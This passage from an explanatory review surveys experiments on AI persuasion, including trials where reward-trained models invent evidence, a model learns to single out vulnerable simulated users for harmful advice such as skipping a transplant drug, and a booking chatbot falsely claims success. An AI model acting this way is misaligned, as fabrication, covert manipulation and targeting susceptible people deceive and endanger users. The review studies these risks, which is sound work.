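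The claim-counting explanation fits the coached debaters less well. Coaching raised their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies an increase from roughly three to between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters chose stronger claims, or their arguments had some other quality that a count of claims misses. Still, across all 13 groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasion.

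In most of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts, which suggests that stories did not fail in the earlier trials only because machines told them. The persuaders picked their own strategies, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison.

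Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. A campaign that wanted a lasting change of opinion would have to keep talking to people, though a shift that lasts a week may be enough before an election.

### Whether fact-heavy persuasion is rational

These trials offer some support for calling the chatbots' success rational persuasion. Facts persuaded people more than psychological techniques did, and removing facts and reasons eliminated most of the effect.

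People might instead have deferred to the chatbots because they trust machines. Jillian Fisher, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Science News that she suspects people see humans as more fallible. But Waldron describes another experiment in which an AI's arguments weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories even when they thought the AI was a human expert. Trust in machines can't explain that result, though trust in experts might. The contest with the debaters is stronger evidence against deference, because nobody had told people that they were talking to an AI, and humans who made more claims were also more persuasive.

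The number of claims might itself work as a sign of authority. Someone who hears 37 claims in fifteen minutes may conclude that the case is strong without weighing any of them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues accept this as one of three explanations that their data can't separate. The others are that each claim adds a little persuasion, and that a longer list is more likely to contain the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. A patient who gets the shot because one of 37 arguments answers her real worry has responded to a reason. If she gets it because of the number of arguments, she has responded to a poor reason or none, since a chatbot can produce 37 arguments for almost anything.

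False claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones. In the trials with debaters, both had about the same association with persuasion and with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. People were barely more likely to say their partner had "lied or made things up" when more of the claims were false (the correlation was 0.05). They may still have been reasoning properly, since a person can draw a sensible conclusion from a false premise she has no reason to doubt. Even so, on Noggle's account, a sender who knowingly gives people false beliefs is manipulating them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend on whoever builds and runs the system, because its audience can't be relied on to catch the errors.

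Checking every claim would not be enough, because even accurate claims can "mislead by omission", as Rand told Waldron. The accuracy scores in these trials don't measure omission, since the fact-checking models judged only what the chatbots said. For example, a chatbot that accurately described the five most favorable vaccine trials and left out the other twenty would score 100 percent.

The Massachusetts result suggests that the selection of facts matters a great deal, because the same model moved similar people in opposite directions depending on which side the researchers had assigned to it. Participants in these election trials knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Listeners who fully allowed for this, as the judge does in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, wouldn't on average move towards the chatbot's side both when it argued for yes and when it argued for no,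 unless they had underestimated how much there was to say for each. That is possible with an unfamiliar question like psychedelics, but it seems at least as likely that many people treated a one-sided selection of facts as a fair sample, like the patients who read about the best of five flu trials.

Argyle writes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that persuasion by the better argument works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. In these trials, people heard from only one side before they gave their final rating. A trial could instead have them talk to a chatbot for each side, in random order, and measure how much of the first one's effect remains after the second.

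## Trials of AI messages that measure behaviour

A health department or a charity usually wants people to act, for example by getting vaccinated or donating, and winning an argument may not make them do so. In the trials of human-written messages, the flu texts that got the most people vaccinated contained almost no argument. The advantage that facts had in the political conversations might therefore disappear when researchers measure behaviour.

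### Signatures and donations

In the largest test so far, facts did lose their advantage when the outcome was behaviour. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 14,779 British adults talk to a language model. Most of the conversations were about a real petition, on subjects such as child poverty, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs on farms. After about seven minutes, people could go to a separate website and sign with their name and email address. Only those who completed every step counted as having signed. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling.

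In a first experiment, in September 2025, the conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points over the control group. People also gave the petition's sponsor about 8 pence more of their study bonus. In a second, in March 2026, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 points on average. This time the researchers randomly gave each chatbot one of eight instructions:

| Instruction to the chatbot | Rise in signing (points) |
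|---|---|
| Choose freely among all the strategies below | 23.7 |
| Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Lead the person through a series of growing commitments | 20.6 |
| Arouse empathy and moral outrage | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Have the person imagine regretting not acting | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
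| Give facts about what one person's action achieves | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Give facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The instruction to give facts about the issue had worked best in the earlier political trials. It again changed people's support for the petition the most, but it was the least effective at getting them to sign. In the first experiment, it moved support almost three times as far as other prompts did, while signing rose by about 12 points with it and 13 points with the others. So facts about the issue seem to increase signing about as much as other appeals do, or slightly less.

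With about 1,000 people per instruction, chance could easily shift the difference between two instructions by four points. The 7.5-point gap between free choice and facts about the issue is too large to attribute to chance, but the order of the instructions between them is uncertain.

Changes in support did not predict signing. Across the eight instructions, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.18. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, it was 0.05. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues conclude that findings about attitudes may not apply well to behaviour. The correlations are weak evidence for this. With only eight instructions, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8. The instructions also differed so little in their effect on signing that much of the variation may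 be noise, which pulls a correlation towards zero. O'Keefe's much larger review of human-written messages found no such mismatch between attitudes and behaviour.

The conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, and raised signing mostly among people who did. Someone who already agrees may only need help getting round to signing, as patients who respond to reminders may only need help getting round to acting. This would explain why facts are good at persuading doubters but not especially good at getting signatures.

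A reward for signatures would therefore train a model to use facts about the issue less often. Suppose a model relies on facts in 90 percent of its conversations and on growing commitments in the other 10 percent. Commitments have a 4.4-point advantage over facts, so with b at 0.02, the formula for reward training would raise their share to about 50 percent. Moral outrage and imagined regret each have an advantage between zero and 4.4 points, so if either replaced commitments in this example, its share would end up between 10 and 50 percent.

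It is less clear that this would make the model more manipulative. Helping people plan when to do something they already want to do is hard to object to. Asking them for larger and larger commitments is more suspect, because it uses their wish to seem consistent and probably works best on those who don't notice the technique. The researchers also told every persuasive chatbot not to reveal that it was trying to persuade, so even the one that gave facts about the issue was partly covert.

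Facts about what an action achieves may be more useful to a charity than facts about the problem. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, who also ran the contest between AI and elite debaters, compared an AI with 18 professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The researchers told the AI to use only one strategy: giving concrete facts about how individual donations lead to measurable results. After the conversation, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

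The experiment shows that a charity can raise money with an appeal built on evidence. This fits the research on fear appeals, in which the useful addition was telling people that the recommended action works. The experiment doesn't show that facts beat other appeals, because the AI used only one strategy and differed from the canvassers in many other ways. People rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasive mechanisms measured, including emotional ones. The biggest difference was in how much it had helped them plan, which it hadn't been instructed to do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that people who felt persuaded may have given high ratings on everything.

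The effect on giving didn't last. When the researchers offered people a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

### Chatbots instructed to manipulate

The petition experiments compared persuasive strategies, most of which are not clearly manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested manipulation more directly, in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Each person stated a view and then either talked to the AI model Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or read a set of cards with mostly one-sided arguments. The researchers always gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In some conversations they told it to use specific manipulative cues. In others they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people or invent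 misinformation.

People who had discussed a policy could then sign what they believed was a real petition and donate part of a bonus. Those who had discussed investments divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could stake a real bonus on that choice. In the health experiments, people chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and one with a lower risk of side effects. They could ask to consult a health adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

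In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of replies contained at least one manipulative cue when the researchers asked the chatbot to use cues, and 8.8 percent did when they gave it only a goal. The 8.8 percent figure matters for training because rewards act on what a model already writes. If each reply had the same, independent chance of containing a cue, a person who received five replies from a chatbot given only a goal would have a 37 percent chance of seeing at least one. These rates are approximate because the AI judge that assessed the replies had trouble with borderline cases.

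The table summarizes the statistically significant differences between the manipulative chatbots, the chatbots with only a goal, and the cards.

| Domain | Opponents who switched sides | Others who became more convinced | Signed a petition or asked for expert advice | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Both chatbots beat the cards | Both chatbots beat the cards | Both chatbots beat the cards | None |
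| Finance | Both chatbots beat the cards | Manipulative beat goal-only, which beat the cards | None | Both chatbots beat the cards |
| Health | Manipulative beat goal-only and the cards | Goal-only did worse than the cards | None | None |

The manipulative chatbots did not get significantly more people to act than the chatbots with only a goal in any domain. If that pattern holds, rewarding a model for getting people to act would do little to increase its use of manipulative cues. But a real difference can be too small for a trial to detect and still affect what a model learns in training. The goal-only chatbots also used some manipulative cues, so the comparison is between more and less manipulation.

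The health result is more worrying, because instructing the model to manipulate raised the share of people who switched from one supplement to the other. The supplements were fictitious, which may have made people easier to sway, as with the fictional drug in the old experiment on fear. Akbulut and colleagues mention the ban on deception only for the goal-only chatbots, so some of the difference may come from invented claims rather than from guilt or fear. They had checked their judge only on policy, so they didn't count cues in the health conversations, and without that count it is impossible to tell what caused the switching.

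People found the health chatbots more repetitive and less knowledgeable than the chatbots in the other domains, perhaps because the model's safety training made it stick closely to the information it had been given. The cards were also unusually persuasive, possibly because the researchers had presented them as reviews from focus groups. Both factors would make it harder for a chatbot to beat the cards, but neither explains why the manipulative chatbots beat the goal-only ones.

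Akbulut and colleagues also looked at which cues were associated with changes in belief and behaviour. In the policy conversations, people changed their beliefs less often, and acted as the chatbot urged less often, when it had appealed to fear or guilt. They changed their beliefs more often when it had maligned other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. This could mean that training for uptake would reduce guilt appeals but increase attacks on other groups.

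The correlations are too weak to support that forecast. The researchers randomized the instruction to manipulate, but not the individual cues. A chatbot may appeal to guilt more often when someone resists its argument, so guilt could correlate with failure even if it helped a little. The analysis also compared several cues with four outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the correlations could be due to chance. They also come only from conversations about policy, so they may not apply to vaccines or supplements.

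Indian participants were more likely than those in other countries to commit to an action in the policy and health experiments, even though the messages strengthened their beliefs less often. Training a system on changes in belief could therefore give it a misleading signal of where its messages get people to act.

### Vaccination and cancer screening

Trials with real vaccines and screening tests are closer to what a health department does, but they mostly compare an AI with something else. None of the four trials below randomly varied the type of appeal while keeping everything else the same.

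The most impressive result comes from China, where most parents have to pay for the HPV vaccine themselves. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 180 school classes either to usual care, meaning existing local promotion, or to two weeks of access to a chatbot that answered parents' questions. Among the 2,671 parents of girls analysed, 7.1 percent of the chatbot group got their daughter vaccinated or made an appointment, compared with 1.8 percent under usual care. Most of these were appointments, and only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the usual-care group had received the vaccine by the end of the two weeks.

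The chatbot nearly quadrupled vaccinations and bookings but had no detectable effect on parents' stated willingness to vaccinate or their confidence in the vaccine. A developer who rewarded it for either of those attitudes would have concluded that it was useless. About 70 percent of parents in both groups were willing to vaccinate at the start, so many only needed to act, and the chatbot seems to have helped them do so. Among parents who were offered it, knowledge of HPV improved and almost half consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18 percent of the others.

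The trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot's answers from that of the extra attention, because the control group got nothing new. Parents asked the chatbot nearly 17,000 questions, most often about safety and side effects, and many about practical matters such as eligibility and cost. The invitation to use the chatbot also reminded them that the vaccine exists, and reminders alone raise vaccination.

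Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, used a tougher comparison. They randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom to one of four groups. One group saw no message. The others spent at least three minutes reading government material about the vaccine, talking to GPT-4o in its normal style, or talking to GPT-4o in a more conversational style with short replies. The researchers told both chatbots each parent's main reason for not having vaccinated their child.

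The government material did at least as well as the chatbots. Immediately afterwards, it had raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations compared with no message, while the normal chatbot had raised it by 0.48 and the chatty one by 0.33. After 45 days, only the government material still had a detectable effect, of 0.17. None of the messages detectably raised vaccination, donations to an immunization charity or clicks on a link for booking an appointment. The trial was small for detecting changes in vaccination, and 45 days may be too short for busy parents to arrange it.

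More parents also dropped out of the chatbot groups, and in a real campaign people who close the chat would count as failures too. In the two chatbot groups, 72 parents opened the survey but never answered the main question, compared with 20 in the other two groups, which were about the same size.

In an exploratory analysis, parents reported higher intentions to vaccinate after conversations that stressed collective benefits or outside approval, and lower intentions after those focused on personal empathy. Empathy may not have caused the lower intentions, because a worried parent is likely to draw more sympathy from a chatbot and is also less likely to want the vaccine.

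A smaller trial, *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), also had mixed results. It enrolled 177 adults in Hong Kong who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Half took a five-week online course with a chatbot built around motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people find their own reasons to change. The others got links to government websites. The course made people feel readier to be vaccinated, but it did not detectably reduce hesitancy, the main outcome, more than the links did. The course combined lessons with conversation, so either could have produced the gain in readiness.

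AI messages raised people's intention to take a stool test for bowel cancer more than expert-written material did. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) recruited 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened for the disease. Compared with no health message, a patient information page from a medical journal raised their intention to take the test by 7.5 points out of 100, while a single AI message and a motivational-interviewing chatbot each raised it by about 13 points. Neither AI approach did better than the information page at raising intentions to have a colonoscopy, a much more unpleasant procedure. The trial didn't track whether anyone got screened.

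The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate the tactics in its own single messages on a scale from 0 to 3. The ratings give an idea of the appeals a model uses before anyone trains it on screening results. Social norms, mainly family responsibility and the example of peers, scored 2.06. Appeals to identity scored 1.49, facts 1.41 and emotion 1.35.

The chatbot used a different mix of appeals. It taught the person something in about two thirds of its turns and asked about feelings in only 22 percent. Yet its effect on intentions was close to that of the single messages. The mix may not have mattered much, but the conversation and the message differed in many other ways, so a worse format could have offset a better mix. Two clinicians judged all 100 of the AI texts they reviewed to be accurate, so the extra persuasion didn't obviously depend on false claims.

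### Emotion without action

Some experiments with AI compare emotional messages with factual ones. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave American parents two possible versions of 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. Some parents read a neutral report. Others read AI-written letters about the same two futures, in the voice of either an imaginary stranger or their own child as an adult. To write as the child, the AI used the child's name, age, gender and location.

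The letters were emotional climate forecasts, and they increased parents' empathy with people living in 2050. But they had no detectable effect on support for climate policies or on donations to a tree-planting charity. Letters from the parent's own child did no better than letters from a stranger. Parents who read either kind of letter also thought the good future was less likely than parents who read the report did. That may have cancelled some of the benefit of empathy, since people have less reason to support a policy if they think it won't happen.

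The result for donations is inconclusive. The share of parents who donated was 3 points higher with the stranger's letters and 4 points higher with the child's, and the data are compatible with anything from a drop of 2 points to a rise of about 10. If the 4-point advantage were real, training with b at 0.02 would raise the share of such letters from 10 to about 45 percent. An effect too small for a trial of 1,654 people to detect could therefore still change what an optimized system writes.

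On the other hand, the analysis probably makes the letters look more effective than they would to a charity that counted everyone it contacted. It included only parents who read both futures, which left 659 in the report group but only 515 and 480 in the letter groups. The researchers had planned for groups of equal size, so more parents seem to have stopped reading the letters than the report.

Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, compared emotional and rational appeals using eight versions of a chatbot that asked 360 people to support a wildlife charity. Half used statistics and research, and half used personal stories with strong grief or joy. They also varied whether the chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, and whether it sounded authoritative or submissive. After three minutes, people said how much of an imaginary €10 they would give.

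The emotional and rational chatbots did not differ significantly. But with about 180 people on each side, the experiment would probably have missed any difference smaller than 0.3 standard deviations, which is about the average effect of a fear appeal. In a separate check, many people did not recognize the pessimistic rational chatbots as rational, and an appeal full of statistics about dying animals can still be emotional.

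People trusted the pessimistic chatbots less and thought them less competent, but promised them slightly more money. The difference in promised money was only borderline significant. If the effect is real, rewarding chatbots for donations would favour ones that people trust less. The charity was fictitious, and the researchers had told every chatbot to make up realistic data and stories, so even the rational appeals used invented evidence.

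AI can also write effective appeals for real charities. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, people and GPT-4.5 wrote short social media posts for six cancer charities. Readers divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities without knowing who had written each post. In the first experiment, AI posts raised an average of 14.2 percent of the bonus and human posts 12.7 percent. In the second, where the human writers competed for cash prizes, the figures were 13.3 and 10.5 percent.

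The AI posts used more positive emotion, more moral language, longer words and a more varied vocabulary than the human posts. The two sets did not differ clearly in negative emotion, so the AI's advantage probably didn't come from gloomier appeals. The researchers didn't randomly vary any of these features, so the results don't show that emotional or moral language increased donations.

The evidence that guilt reduces donations comes from conversations between people, not from AI appeals. *Persuasion for Good* (2019) collected online chats in which one person tried to persuade another to give to a children's charity. In the original analysis, providing information about the donation itself was the only persuasion strategy significantly associated with giving, and emotional appeals had almost no association. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) used a language model to label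 the strategies in 1,017 of these chats. People donated in 32.7 percent of the 104 chats that contained a guilt appeal and in 56.0 percent of the rest. Of the 22 individual strategies tested, guilt was the only one significantly linked to less giving.

This only partly eases the worry that training on donations would produce models that guilt-trip people, because guilt may be a sign that a conversation is already going badly. A persuader whose partner has just agreed to give has no reason to say that children are starving, while one who has just been refused might try it as a last resort. Adjusting for the partner's mood and interest shrank the association by about half, and more detailed measures might shrink it further.

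The petition experiment comes closer to a fair test, because the researchers randomly chose which chatbots would have people imagine regretting their inaction. These chatbots got at least as many signatures as those that gave facts about the issue. Regret isn't the same as guilt, and signing a petition is a smaller commitment than giving money. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that training a charity's chatbot on donors' responses will stop it from using guilt.

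## Training experiments that reward persuasion

Most of the trials so far compared messages or instructions, so they can only suggest which appeals training would favour. Several teams have tested directly for drift towards manipulation by training models to persuade. They nearly always used a simulated audience, because training takes thousands of audience responses and a language model can supply them cheaply. In the most detailed of these experiments, the main change was that the models made more things up.

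### Invented evidence in the courtroom

Wei and colleagues rewarded a model playing a prosecutor for raising a simulated juror's estimate that the defendant was guilty. They used 1,221 trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, keeping 100 for testing. Each trial came with a file of evidence that only the prosecutor could see. They instructed the prosecutor to choose what to reveal and to be honest about it.

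Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, played the prosecutor, and a larger model played the juror. The juror was either "neutral", starting at a 50 percent chance of guilt, or "stubborn", starting at 10 percent and told to demand overwhelming proof. Over 100 training steps, the prosecutor argued batches of cases and became more likely to produce the arguments that had moved the juror furthest.

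Training made both models far more persuasive. Against the stubborn juror, the smaller model's average gain rose from 49 to 86 percentage points and the larger one's from 37 to 86, out of a possible 90. Invented claims also rose, from about one per game to more than six. The smaller model made something up in nearly every game after training against the stubborn juror, compared with 73 percent of games after training against the neutral one.

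In one case, two men stood accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor model opened mostly with real evidence, such as a constable finding the clothes under a bed, and the juror's estimate of guilt rose from 10 to 45 percent. The model's written reasoning before its next argument listed the lack of a direct admission as the remaining problem. The model then cited a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from a pub. Neither was in the file, and the trial took place no later than 1913, before surveillance video existed.

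The number of different misaligned strategies per game, which include distortion and coercion, rose by more than 25 percent. This measure counts each strategy once per game, however often the model uses it, so a game with one false claim scores the same as a game with ten. The increase is therefore not directly comparable to the sixfold rise in invented claims.

Wei and colleagues also tested the trained models on two tasks that were not part of the training. In one, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. In the other, a nutritionist tries to persuade a patient to do things that will raise their energy levels, working from facts such as that exercise helps and herbal tea doesn't. Both models invented substantially more claims after the courtroom training, and the larger model's count more than doubled. A department that trained a chatbot to persuade people about one subject would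 have reason to recheck its accuracy on others. The nutrition test is small, though, with 28 games built from the same five facts.

A 14-billion-parameter model, still small by current standards, showed the same pattern in the courtroom. Wei and colleagues leave open whether much larger models would change in the same way.

### What moved the juror

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games against the stubborn juror to find out which strategies earned the reward. In some games, they told the prosecutor to use only one of the 42 strategies on their list, which made rare strategies more common. For each strategy, they checked whether games that contained it ended with a higher estimate of guilt than usual for that case, model and type of instruction.

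Misrepresenting evidence, inventing evidence and "belief coercion" were among the strategies most strongly associated with larger gains, and training increased these three the most. Belief coercion means telling the juror what to conclude, for example by announcing that the probability of guilt is now over 90 percent. Logical argument and anchoring (giving an early reference point for later judgments) were also associated with larger gains. The reward therefore favored any strategy that worked, whether or not it was dishonest, and these models could easily fabricate evidence.

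Wei and colleagues give examples of aligned strategies that were associated with larger gains, but these don't include storytelling or emotional appeals. Even if emotional appeals worked poorly here, that would be a poor guide to how patients or donors would respond, because the stubborn juror had instructions to discount "merely rhetorical arguments".

The associations also don't prove that each strategy caused the gain. The prosecutor sees the juror's latest estimate before each new argument, so it may announce a 90 percent probability of guilt mainly when it is already winning. That would make belief coercion look more effective than it is. This explanation fits invention less well, because the model in the theft case invented a confession while the juror was still doubtful.

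### Lying or losing track

A model that invents a claim could be lying, or it could have lost track of what was in the file. To find out which, Wei and colleagues showed models their own fabrications and asked whether each one was true. One case involved a man who shot and killed another during a ghost scare in Hammersmith in 1804. The claim was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night.

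The researchers asked the models in two ways whether their claims were true. Sometimes the model got only the case and the evidence. At other times it got the whole argument up to the point where it had made the claim, and the judge interrupted to demand a truthful answer. The models accepted more of the false claims as true when asked in the middle of the argument. They also became worse at recognizing fabrications as training went on, even though the fabrications became more obvious.

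So at least some of the invention isn't deliberate. This fits Klenk's idea of manipulation as indifference better than it fits definitions that require an intention to mislead. It also means a health department can't rely on asking its chatbot whether a draft is accurate, particularly after training the chatbot to persuade.

### Remedies that faded and remedies that held

Wei and colleagues' simplest remedy was to define all 42 strategies in the prosecutor's instructions and forbid the 11 misaligned ones. Before any reward training, this cut misaligned strategies by 6 percent in the smaller model and 14 percent in the larger. Training the models to imitate games free of misaligned strategies helped more. When the examples came from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, the cuts were 45 and 16 percent, respectively.

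Most of this wore off once the reward training began, though the models that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the others. In one game, the prosecutor wrote in its private reasoning that it would avoid every forbidden strategy, including false claims. In its argument, it then gave a letter an invented date and wrote that estate records had confirmed it.

Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy that appeared in a game. The largest possible gain against the stubborn juror was 0.9. The table compares the results, with the smaller model's figure first.

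| Training | Change in misaligned strategies | Change in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for persuasion only | Up more than 25% in both | About +76% and +132% |
| With penalties | −56.7% and −55.3% | +27.3% and +26.0% |
| With penalties, after imitating GPT-5.4-mini | −72.1% and −60.5% | +31.0% and +48.5% |

The starting points differ slightly, because the models trained with penalties also had the list of permitted and forbidden strategies. Even so, the penalties clearly removed much of the gain that invention had brought, though the models still became more persuasive than they had been. In the case of the stolen clothes, a penalized model won a conviction in two rounds without the confession or the video.

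Penalties reduced coercion more than distortion, perhaps partly because the penalty, like the count, applies once per strategy. A prosecutor loses 0.3 whether it invents one witness or six people and a letter, so false claims after the first add no penalty. A department that copied this remedy would do better to penalize each false claim.

The penalty also depends on software that recognizes the strategies. The same model played the juror, labelled the strategies for the penalty and counted them in the final evaluation, so some of the improvement could come from the trained models learning to use strategies it doesn't detect. Human annotators checked a few transcripts from penalized models, which makes it unlikely that the whole improvement is illusory, but they checked none from the models trained for persuasion alone.

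Extra training made the models almost perfect at telling real evidence from invented evidence, but they still used about as many misaligned strategies as before. Penalties made the models behave better without making them much better at spotting fabrications. Being able to identify a false claim does not lead a model to leave it out if the reward is the same either way.

### Competing for votes, sales and likes

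In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used settings closer to ordinary campaigning. Their models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, short speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. Twenty people simulated by GPT-4o-mini then compared two versions and chose the one that would win their purchase, vote or like. El and Zou trained each model to imitate the versions that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

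The gains were small, with the trained models' messages beating the originals in 50.1 to 57.5 percent of matchups. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check about a thousand new messages in each setting for five kinds of problem. The table gives the share of messages with each problem, as a range where the two training methods gave different results.

| Problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
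|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9%, then 1.3–1.4% | 2.3%, then 2.4–2.6% |
| Disinformation in speeches | 5.7%, then 7.0–7.2% | 5.1%, then 6.4% |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.7%, then 29.9–30.0% | 23.0%, then 24.5–25.0% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7%, then 4.0–4.8% | 7.8%, then 5.5–6.6% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6%, then 1.7–1.9% | 1.0%, then 1.2–1.4% |

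The relative changes sound much larger. El and Zou's summary, presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, reports 188.6 percent more disinformation on social media. That is a rise from about 17 posts in a thousand to about 48, for one model trained with one method. Llama's social media posts contained less disinformation after training. The summary also pairs a 4.9 percent gain in vote share with a 22.3 percent increase in disinformation, but the vote gain comes from Llama and the disinformation increase from Qwen.

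The test for "disinformation" checks only whether a message contains numbers or quantitative claims that the source doesn't. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. The test would also flag a correct number that wasn't in the source, and it would miss an invented endorsement that contained no figure.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biography. This time, disinformation in speeches didn't rise on average. On social media it fell in three of the four combinations of model and method and rose by 77 percent in the fourth. Populist language rose in all eight combinations across the two audiences, by between 1.4 and 5.9 percentage points. Misrepresentation in sales also rose in all eight, but the numbers are so small that several of the rises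 could be noise.

El and Zou compare the trained models only with the originals, but any further training can change how a model writes. A control trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change came from the audience's choices.

El and Zou also tried to train an OpenAI model through the company's service, which rejected the election data but accepted the sales and social media data. A campaign could avoid this restriction by training an open model, as they did for their main results.

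### Finding the users who respond

These experiments measure how a model writes to its audience as a whole. A system that has information about each person could manipulate only the people who are susceptible.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some users wanted help with a temptation or a difficult decision, some wanted to make a booking, and others asked about politics. After each round, the researchers trained the model to imitate the best-rated conversations and avoid the worst-rated ones.

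When all the simulated users gave higher ratings to harmful replies, the model learned to write them within a few rounds. In one conversation, an organ transplant patient asks whether it is safe to skip a daily dose of an anti-rejection drug. The trained model suggests taking "a little break". The patient skips the dose, enjoys the day and reports back happily, which can earn the model better ratings for the rest of the conversation.

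The researchers then made only a small minority of users vulnerable in this way and gave the model notes about each user's character. Even when 2 percent were vulnerable, the model learned to pick them out. Two versions of a user called Mateo sent the model the same message about losing his temper with his staff and his wife. When the notes described Mateo as independent, the model praised his honesty and offered to help him find the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, the model blamed his staff and family for being weak and told him to assert his dominance.

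A health department that connected its messaging system to patient records would give it similar notes. The system could learn to send trial results to most people and guilt appeals to anxious ones, and the overall rate of guilt appeals would hardly change. If 2 percent of messages were manipulative, a random check of 50 would have a 36 percent chance of finding none. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the problem either. The model trained on a group of users in which 2 percent were vulnerable scored about the same as before training.

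The remedies worked only in part. Mixing in ordinary safety training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the data, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from falsely saying that a failed booking had gone through, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead. This is harder to catch because every sentence may be true, as when the chatbot warned someone that subtitles at a film festival can be tiring.

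Williams and colleagues wrote the vulnerable users' preferences into the simulation, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people reward such replies. It shows that a model will learn to give these replies if some users reward them. The experiment also rewarded the model for users' satisfaction with the conversation, whereas a vaccination campaign would reward it when people got the shot. That reward would not encourage the model to tell a patient to skip treatment, but the model could still learn which patients give in to pressure.

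### A trial with real readers

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested trained models on people. They started with a small Llama model that a developer had modified to remove most of its tendency to refuse requests. It still refused instructions to be persuasive, so they trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied. Next they trained it on a collection of persuasive arguments. Finally they used preference optimization, training the model on pairs of arguments for the same claim to favour the one that had changed readers' opinions more.

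The 835 American participants each read texts on ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny, and rated their agreement before and after. The researchers personalized all the texts except the neutral ones.

| Text | Readers | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 156 | 0.056 |
| Model trained on conspiracy websites | 164 | 0.103 |
| The same model, then trained on persuasive arguments | 175 | 0.178 |
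| The same model, then given preference optimization | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

Training on persuasive arguments increased the effect by 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy-trained model. Preference optimization, the training stage most like rewarding uptake, added only 0.03, which could easily be due to chance.

Rewarding persuasion may still have an effect on real people. With about 175 readers per group, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 0.18 standard deviations to a gain of about 0.24, so the preference stage could have helped nearly as much as the stage before it. Both stages used the same collection of arguments, so the model may have had little left to learn from them. The preference stage also changed the model in steps at least ten times smaller and made fewer passes through the data, so it may hardly have altered what the model wrote.

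Another reason for caution is that GPT-4's texts moved people no more than the neutral ones did, even though the researchers had asked it to be persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger trial, a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points out of 100. Something about the texts, the questions or the measure in the smaller study may have made persuasion unusually hard to detect.

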